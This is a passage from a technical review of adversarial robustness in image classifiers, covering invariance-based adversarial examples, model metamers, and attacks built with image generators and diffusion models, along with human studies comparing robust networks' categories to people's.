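| Standard ResNet-18 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 51 | 80 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 92 | 7 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| Binary-ABS | 77 | 60 | 0 | 8 | 47 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 19 | 27 |

All the robust networks agreed with people less often than the standard one did. The percentages are uncertain, because only about 20 images changed class at 0.3 and about 40 at 0.4. The zero agreement for the network trained at 0.3 nearly follows from its robustness, since a network that keeps its answer throughout the budget will miss any change of class within that budget. The ℓ0 result is stronger evidence of a side effect of robust training, because training under ℓ∞ did not target changes to a few pixels.

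Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the budget grew. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance attacks than a standard network. A network trained at 0.2 was more vulnerable than a standard network to invariance attacks at 0.3 and above, even though its robust accuracy at 0.3 was only 6%.

A network can be proven robust and still ignore changes of class. One network had a proven accuracy of at least 87% under every ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at that budget, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched the labels people gave only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it counts the original labels as the right answers, and many of the altered images no longer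 fit those labels.

A simple defence shows how a network can be so robust and so often wrong. Jacobsen and colleagues' 2019 paper discusses a network that first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.4 can dim the white strokes of a 1 to 0.6 and draw the missing strokes of a 4 at 0.4. People see a grey 4, but the network's first step leaves only the 1.

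### Features that are too robust

Surprisingly, a network that ignores the strokes that distinguish a 3 from a 5 can still classify ordinary test digits well. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the class in the dataset and are very hard to change, but that people don't use. In MNIST, for example, a high number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, even after ℓ∞ changes of 0.4. It is probably of little use for handwriting in general, since anyone can write a bold 1.

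They prove that such features can produce excessive invariance, using an artificial task similar to that of Tsipras and colleagues. The true class z is +1 or −1, and the two most important inputs are

$$x_1=\frac{z}{2},\qquad x_2=\begin{cases}+z & \text{with probability } \tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac1k\right)\\ -z & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

People judge the class by the sign of x₁ alone. In the real world k is large, so x₂ is nearly useless. With k = 100, x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time. But datasets leave out unusual cases, and Tramèr and colleagues model this by lowering k to just above 1. With k = 1.02, x₂ matches the class 99% of the time.

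A classifier that uses only x₂ is therefore right on about 99% of the dataset, and no ℓ∞ change of up to 0.99 can alter its answer. But a change slightly larger than 0.5 is enough to reverse x₁ and with it the true class, so an attacker with a budget of 0.99 can make this classifier wrong on every image. Adversarial training at a budget above 0.5 favours x₂ because the attack can reverse x₁, the only input that defines the class.

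The proof shows that this can happen, and the certified MNIST network is evidence that it does. The network is robust on test digits that were not in its training data, so it must rely on patterns common to the whole dataset. These patterns must differ from the ones people use, because people see a new class while the network's prediction stays the same.

One remedy is to vary the misleading features during training. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that an attacker had rotated and shifted before adding an ℓ∞ perturbation. These networks agreed with people more often than networks trained without rotations and shifts, but the ones trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than a standard network.

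### Natural photographs

The same conflict arises when an attacker pastes a small object into a photograph. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. The change had an ℓ2 size of 19, and random noise of the same size was imperceptible. The usual ImageNet budget does not allow a change this large. On CIFAR-10, some defences aim for robustness at 32/255, but attacks by Tsipras and colleagues at that budget turned images into other classes. The invalid images found by AutoAttack suggest that class changes can occur even at 8/255.

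*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) searches for changes to ImageNet images that a network ignores, without limiting the size of the change. The method starts from a source photograph, such as a goose, and moves it step by step towards a target photograph, such as a terrier. Each step leaves out the part of the move along the input gradient, because to a first approximation only that part changes the network's confidence. If the move is (3, 4) and the gradient points along the first coordinate, the remaining move is (0, 4). The gradient is only one direction out of about 150,000, so removing it changes the move very little. A small extra step then restores any lost confidence in "goose".

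For both standard and adversarially trained networks, the final images looked much more like the target than like the source, but the networks still assigned them to the source class. The table gives results for two ResNet-50s and two DeiT-S vision transformers. The researchers also blended each source with pairs of final images in many proportions. The last column gives the share of blends for which confidence in the source class was no more than 0.1 below its starting value.

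| Network | Average difference from target (steps out of 255) | Confidence in source class, original photograph | Blends keeping that confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 2.0 | 0.99 | 51 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 7.4 | 0.88 | 79 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 2.8 | 0.85 | 67 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 11.7 | 0.76 | 43 |

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to changes far beyond the training budget. Results on blends of the source and target images support this for ResNet-50 but not for DeiT-S. Blends are also ambiguous to people, so keeping the source class isn't always a mistake. The distances are evidence against the conclusion for both architectures, because images that keep the source class must stay farther from the target on robust networks than on standard ones. The final images for the standard networks are essentially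 ordinary adversarial examples for the target photograph.

### Model metamers

Invariance can also be tested inside a network. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from random noise and changed it by gradient descent until the network's activations in a chosen layer matched those for a natural image. They call the result a model metamer, after physically different lights that people see as the same colour. They accepted a metamer only if the activations were far more similar than for random pairs of images and the network gave the metamer and the natural image the same class.

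The procedure resembles Engstrom and colleagues' recovery of images from a network's representation. If a network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognise its metamers. To test this, Feather and colleagues made metamers from many layers and networks and asked about 20 people in each experiment to sort them into 16 categories.

For ten standard networks, people's recognition of the metamers fell from layer to layer and was close to chance in the last ones. Most metamers from those last layers looked like noise. They show how little of an image's visible content the late layers need, but they are not invariance-based adversarial examples in Tramèr and colleagues' sense, because people see no class in them.

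People recognised metamers from all five adversarially trained vision networks significantly more often than those from standard networks. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. People still recognised late-layer metamers less often than natural images, and their recognition rates were inflated because they chose among only 16 categories. Training on stylised images, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make metamers more recognisable either, so a preference for texture cannot explain the mismatch between networks and people.

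More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 networks the correlation was 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified AlexNets were equally robust, yet one had much more recognisable metamers than the other. According to Feather and colleagues, this can happen because a robust network gives the same class to images that people cannot tell apart, but may also treat as identical images that people can easily tell apart.

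Metamers also indicate which invariances are specific to one network. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50 but did better on those from adversarially trained networks. Across all layers and networks, how well people recognised metamers closely followed how well other networks did. Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes some, but not all, of the invariances specific to a network.

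This can be true even though adversarial training made invariance worse on MNIST. A network can lose private invariances in its layers and still give one answer across a region that contains two classes. The MNIST tests measured the final answer, and they used budgets of 0.3 to 0.4, about 20 times the usual ImageNet budget.

A more demanding search weakens the advantage of robust networks. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) looked for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image in a chosen layer while keeping a similar score for one class. This search explores a wider range of images than metamers, which match the reference in the chosen layer. Twenty-five people sorted the resulting images into 12 categories. Whichever layer the search had used, they recognised images from a ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3 more often than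 those from a standard one. But the gap narrowed with depth. For the robust network, recognition was best when the search maximised differences in pixels and worst when it maximised them in a deep layer, while the standard network showed the opposite trend.

The search used a generator trained on natural pictures, which probably made the standard network's images look less like noise than metamers do. The decline with depth may also be specific to ℓ2 training. When the images came from a network trained under ℓ∞, the rate at which other ℓ∞-trained networks recognized them stayed high or rose with depth, although Tausani and colleagues did not test those images on people.

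### Budgets that vary by image

The training budget could vary with how far each image lies from another class. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) gives each training image its own budget. After about ten epochs with a uniform budget, it lowers an image's budget whenever PGD changes the network's prediction. Images close to a class boundary end up with small budgets. *CAT* (2020) starts every budget at zero and raises it only while the network still classifies the attacked image correctly, up to a fixed maximum.

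Both methods measure the distance to the network's class boundary, which may not be where people see the class change. If a network already ignores the strokes that turn a 3 into a 5, PGD will fail on that digit and the method will leave that digit's budget large. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a survey, calls adaptive budgets a good exploration but says they reflect the difficulty adversarial training has in finding proper decision boundaries. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) sets budgets by the network's loss on each unaltered image, so they also depend on the network.

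At a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, only some perturbations change the class that people see. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022) therefore try to align the network's predictions with human ones during training. They report better robust accuracy than earlier defences at both 16/255 and 8/255. These results measure resistance to ordinary attacks, so they don't establish that the network changes its prediction when the real class changes. In 2023, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* stated that no existing method improved robustness to invariance-based examples while preserving robustness to ordinary ones.

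## Attacks made with an image generator

Most changes that leave a picture's subject the same fall outside a pixel budget. Repainting a car or moving it slightly, for example, changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255. Some attacks therefore drop the budget and search among natural-looking images, either by altering colours or textures or by adjusting the inputs and internal activations of an image generator. Adversarial training does not directly constrain how a network classifies such images, so these attacks test its features in conditions it was not trained for.

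*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) defines an unconstrained adversarial example as any image that a classifier and a perfect human labeller put in different classes. The correct label is harder to establish when there is no limit on how much an attack can change the pixels. Researchers can usually keep the original label after a small change, but after a large one they have to ask people or assume that the label still holds.

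### Changing colour and texture

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong et al., 2020) presents two attacks, one that changes colour and one that changes texture. The colour attack converts a photograph to greyscale and passes it to a colourisation network, which accepts hints in the form of small patches of colour at chosen positions. The attack adjusts these hints by gradient descent until the classifier predicts the target class. To keep the result plausible, the hints start from the true colours in regions where the network predicts colour with high confidence, such as grey roads. Objects that could have many colours, such as umbrellas, can change colour.

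The texture attack shifts the texture statistics of the attacked image towards those of a photograph of the target class. It computes these statistics from a standard network's activations, and adds a small term to the loss that pushes the classifier towards predicting the target class.

Both attacks reached the target class on a standard ResNet-50 at least 98% of the time. For one version of the colour attack, the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.45, compared with about 0.05 for two ordinary pixel attacks. In a test of realism, 598 people saw an altered and an original picture for three seconds and picked the more realistic one. They picked the altered picture about 47% of the time for this colour attack and 43% for a texture attack, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the two apart. They did not have to say which class the pictures showed.

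Bhattad and colleagues then tested the images made using the ResNet-50 on two ResNet-152 networks. The table shows the percentage of these images that each network misclassified, with ranges across each attack's settings.

| Attack | Standard ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes (two attacks) | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Colour (four settings) | 6.5–17.4 | 10.0–19.4 |
| Texture (four settings) | 10.9–22.3 | 2.1–6.9 |

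In every setting, the texture attack fooled the adversarially trained network less than a third as often as the standard one. The colour attack fooled both about equally often. The colour changes are smooth over large areas, so these results fit the evidence that robust networks respond less to fine texture and more to coarse patterns. But the attack never used the robust network's own gradients, so the figures measure how well it transfers to that network. A direct attack would probably succeed much more often.

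A colour typical of a class's background can also lead a classifier to predict that class. When Bhattad and colleagues let the attack change the colourising network, without colour hints, the colours became unrealistic but matched the target class. In one picture of a car, the grey road turned blue and the classifier labelled the image a tench, a kind of fish. The classifier was a standard one, so the example does not show that robust networks make the same association.

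### Changing a generator's activations

Colour and texture are only two of the properties that an attack could change. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, let a generator determine the possible changes. They used BigGAN, which turns a list of random numbers and a class label into an image through a series of layers. Early layers mostly set the shape and position of objects, and late layers set textures and other fine detail. The attack adds a perturbation p_i to the output of each layer g_i:

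$$a_i = g_i(a_{i-1}) + \sigma_i \odot p_i$$

Here a_i is the list of activations passed to the next layer, and σ_i is the normal spread of each activation, so a perturbation of 1 has a comparable size everywhere. Gradient descent reduces the gap between the classifier's highest logit and the logit of a randomly chosen target class. The limit on the total ℓ2 size of the perturbations starts small and grows until the classifier predicts the target.

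The changes are often easy to describe. One darkened the sky and added lava to an image of a volcano, which the classifier then labeled "goldfish". Another caused a mountain tent to be labeled "Norwich terrier", partly by adding a dog-shaped rock. A person who did not know the study's purpose judged the images, and Dunn and colleagues excluded those that no longer showed the original class.

The table gives the average size of the perturbation that fooled each classifier, so a higher number means a more robust classifier. The columns differ in which layers of the generator the attack could make changes in.

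| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4, not adversarially trained | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained, ℓ2 | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

In their abstract, Dunn and colleagues call adversarial training on pixel changes counterproductive, but their results support this only for attacks that change the generator's first six layers. Those attacks needed about a third as much change to fool the robust networks as to fool the standard ResNet-50. Attacks that changed the last six layers needed 14 to 19 times as much. When attacks could change all layers, the robust networks were more than eight times as hard to fool as the standard ResNet-50 and no harder to fool than the EfficientNet.

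The perturbation sizes also depend on how well the search works. An attack on all layers could leave all but the middle six unchanged, so its smallest successful perturbation should be no larger than that of an attack on the middle six alone. For three of the four classifiers, the average perturbation found by attacking all layers was clearly larger, at 35 or 36 compared with 21 or 22. The averages cover somewhat different images, but a gap this large suggests that the search often misses the smallest change. The threefold difference in the first six layers is harder to dismiss, because both robust networks show it.

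Dunn and colleagues suggest that adversarial training forces a network to rely on high-level properties, such as shape and layout, without ensuring that those properties are reliable. For instance, a robust network may identify an animal by its outline and so misclassify a rock with roughly the same outline. On handwritten digits, adversarial training made no difference to the network's vulnerability to coarse changes, perhaps because such simple images have little fine detail to ignore.

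### Steering a diffusion model

Most recent attacks of this kind use diffusion models. *VENOM* (2025) attributes the change to the poor images and low success rates of earlier generators on large datasets such as ImageNet. *ScoreAdv* (2025) describes the usual procedure. At each step, the diffusion model removes some noise, and the attack then shifts the image along the classifier's gradient for the wrong class. In simplified form, the image x_t at step t moves in the direction

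$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y)+s\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(\tilde y\mid x_t)$$

where y is the class that the picture should show, ỹ is the wrong class and s is the strength of the attack. The diffusion model supplies the first term and the classifier the second.

With a non-robust classifier, this often produces a normal picture of y with an almost invisible perturbation. Collins and colleagues wanted images closer to natural errors, in which misleading content makes a classifier mistake one thing for another. They averaged the classifier's output over transformed copies of the image, which weakens invisible perturbations, and steered the diffusion model partly with a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger".

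The resulting images often fooled networks other than the one used to make them. When Collins and colleagues built them on a standard ResNet-50, with the most similar class as the target, a standard ResNet-152 misclassified 72.1% of them and an adversarially trained ResNet misclassified 65.3%. The adversarially trained network misclassified only 4.9% of ordinary PGD images, compared with 3.0% of unaltered photographs. Collins and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gave no meaningful protection.

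These rates probably overstate the networks' errors, because they treat the class in the prompt as the correct label. A picture that combines a banana and a burger may reasonably be labelled as either, and a diffusion model can fail to draw what the prompt names. When Collins and colleagues used a simpler attack on a large vision transformer, with random target classes, eight other classifiers each misclassified between 32% and 36% of the images. Because these networks were very different, their similar rates suggest that about a third of the images were unclear or wrong regardless of the attack.

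Attacks that start from a photograph avoid part of this problem because the photograph has a known label. *IDATA* (2026) describes an attack that converts the photograph into the diffusion model's internal representation, perturbs only the coarse part, and converts the result back. The paper compares it with eight other attacks, all built on a standard network called Mixer-B. The table gives the percentage of images that each of two versions of the Inception-v3 network misclassified. The standard version misclassified 19.5% of the unaltered images.

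| Attack | Standard Inception-v3 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes (two attacks) | 37.8–38.3 | 20.8–31.7 |
| Colour (two attacks) | 35.9–38.6 | 24.6–31.5 |
| Diffusion (five attacks) | 49.3–60.6 | 41.9–64.4 |

Adversarial training reduced the success of all four pixel and colour attacks, but three of the five diffusion attacks did slightly better against the adversarially trained network. That network is an early one and much weaker than current networks on RobustBench, so the result may not hold for them.

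Transfer attacks also depend on how similar the two networks are. The attack in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) queries the attacked network directly instead. At each denoising step, it tests small changes to the diffusion model's representation and uses the network's output probabilities to choose an update. With 720 queries per image, it lowered the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the best transfer attack. Chen and colleagues report that the strongest versions of their attack also beat transfer attacks on four adversarially trained networks.

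One version steers the diffusion model towards the class that the classifier currently ranks second. This makes the attack stronger, but Chen, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it can add features of that class to the picture. The image-quality scores in these studies measure how natural a picture looks or how close it is to the original, but neither property guarantees that people would still give it the same label.

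### Images on which two robust networks disagree

Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks draw the boundaries between classes where people do, by asking people about images on which two such networks confidently disagree. Tal Golan and colleagues (2020) had earlier changed the pixels of small images to make two networks confidently disagree. People tended to agree with the robust network when the other was a standard one, but when both were robust, the images often showed nothing recognisable. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched over the inputs of BigGAN, whose pictures contain object-like forms.

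They used the four adversarially trained ImageNet networks compared earlier under PGD and AutoAttack. Their search ran as follows.

1. Choose two of the networks and two classes, such as frog for one network and garbage truck for the other. The eight available classes were four animals and four vehicles.
2. Describe each candidate image by 130 numbers. Of these, 128 are BigGAN's random inputs, and the other two set the mixture of the two classes. Scores of 3 and 0, for example, give a mixture of 73% and 27%.
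3. Generate 22 candidate images and compute a loss for each from the probabilities that the networks assign to their own target classes.
4. Move the search towards the candidates with the lowest loss and repeat, for up to 500 rounds.

The loss for networks f₁ and f₂ with target classes A and B is

$$L=-\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x)$$

The loss is 0.21 when both probabilities are 0.9 and 2.31 when one is 0.99 and the other is 0.1, so the search succeeds only when both networks are confident. The search uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot interfere with it.

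The four networks form six pairs, and the eight classes form 56 ordered pairs. Reznik and colleagues ran the search eight times for each combination and kept the three images from each with the strongest disagreement, which gave 1,008 images after a few extra runs. Sixty people recruited online each judged 168 images with no time limit, so every image received ten judgments. Participants chose between the two target classes and rated their answer as certain, hesitating or guessing.

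Reznik and colleagues measured how often each network matched a person's answer on the images made to target it. The rates were 51.3% for the ResNet-101, 50.8% for the ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for the Swin-L and 48.6% for the ViT-B. The majority answer of the other nine people matched a person's answer between 85.0% and 86.8% of the time.

### How much of the result comes from the design

The four rates average 50% because of the experiment's design. The two networks in each pair give opposite answers on every image, and people must choose one of those answers, so each human answer matches exactly one network. Each network also appears in the same number of pairs.

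The networks could have matched people's choices at different rates. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's preferences, that network matched them between 85.5% and 87.9% of the time, which would leave the other three averaging about 38%. In the real experiment, no network came out ahead. Within pairs, the largest split was 57.9% to 42.1%, and none differed significantly from even.

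Two further analyses have the same limitation, because any subset of the answers averages 50% in this design. On images that all ten people classified alike, the networks matched people between 45.3% and 54.5% of the time, and on answers that people rated as certain, between 48.0% and 52.6%. These figures show only that no network was better than the others on clear images and that human indecision does not explain the even split, since people agreed strongly on those images.

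A finer measure, which runs from −1 to 1, also takes confidence into account. It is higher when a network's strongest preferences fall on images where people confidently give the same answer. The ConvNeXt-L scored 0.148, the ResNet-101 0.102, and the two transformers 0.074 and 0.021. Only the first two scores were significantly above zero.

The 17 other robust networks that Reznik and colleagues tested are more informative, because they had no part in making the images and nothing forced their average to 50%. They matched individual people 67.3% of the time on average, ranging from 60.7% to 73.2%. Two people matched each other 81.3% of the time, a gap of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). The 81.3% is a fairer comparison than the 85.0% to 86.8% above, because a majority of nine people is steadier than any one person.

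The original four networks did about as well on images made with the other three, matching people's answers between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time. Much of the disagreement with people was therefore specific to the networks that the search had targeted. When one of them gave an answer that people rejected, most other robust networks gave the same answer as people.

Robust networks also seem to share some mistakes. Pairs of networks agreed 67.2% of the time, but they would agree only about 60% of the time if their mistakes were independent. This estimate assumes that each image has a consensus answer, which people give 90% of the time and the 17 networks give 72% of the time. Those figures roughly reproduce the observed agreement between two people and between a network and a person. Shared mistakes would explain the difference, although some images may simply be harder for every network.

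These rates do not estimate how often a network agrees with people on ordinary photographs, because the images are extreme cases. Each search could try up to 11,000 candidates, and the researchers kept only the strongest disagreements. People also had to choose between two labels, so they could not answer "both" or "neither". They may agree that a strange shape looks more like a frog than a truck without thinking that it shows a frog. The confidence ratings only partly address this, since people can be certain which of two labels fits better even when neither fits well.

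The study also included no standard network, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brings categories closer to human ones. It does support the claim in its title, that robustness does not entail human-like categories. Among the 17 networks, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with accuracy under PGD, but all of them were robust, and a sample that small could miss a moderate trend.

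### Shared and private features

These results may seem to conflict with the experiments in which perturbations built on robust networks changed people's answers, but a partial match between networks and people allows both. Suppose that a network's preference for "frog" over "truck" is the sum of a shared part s, which people also respond to, and a private part p. For two networks, the preferences are

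$$s+p_1 \quad\text{and}\quad s+p_2$$

A positive value means "frog" and a negative one "truck". An attack that pushes the first network towards "frog" can raise both s and p₁, and if s rises enough, people see a frog too. But s affects both networks equally, so it cannot make them disagree. To make the networks disagree, a search has to find images where the private parts differ strongly, such as s = 1, p₁ = 2 and p₂ = −4. The preferences, s + p₁ and s + p₂, are then 3 and −3. People respond only to s, so they say "frog" and agree with the first network. On another image, s may be −1, and people will agree with the second.

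Each method therefore tends to reveal a different part of the same network. The large attacks of Gaziv and colleagues can show that s exists, as can the small share of CIFAR-10 attacks by Bartoldson and colleagues that misled people in the same way as the network. The search for disagreement finds cases where p outweighs s. Neither method measures how much of a network's behaviour on ordinary photographs depends on each part.

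The type of adversarial training may also matter. The perturbations that changed people's answers most came from networks trained under an ℓ2 budget, while Reznik and colleagues tested only networks trained under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Running their search on ℓ2-trained networks would show whether those networks share more features with people.
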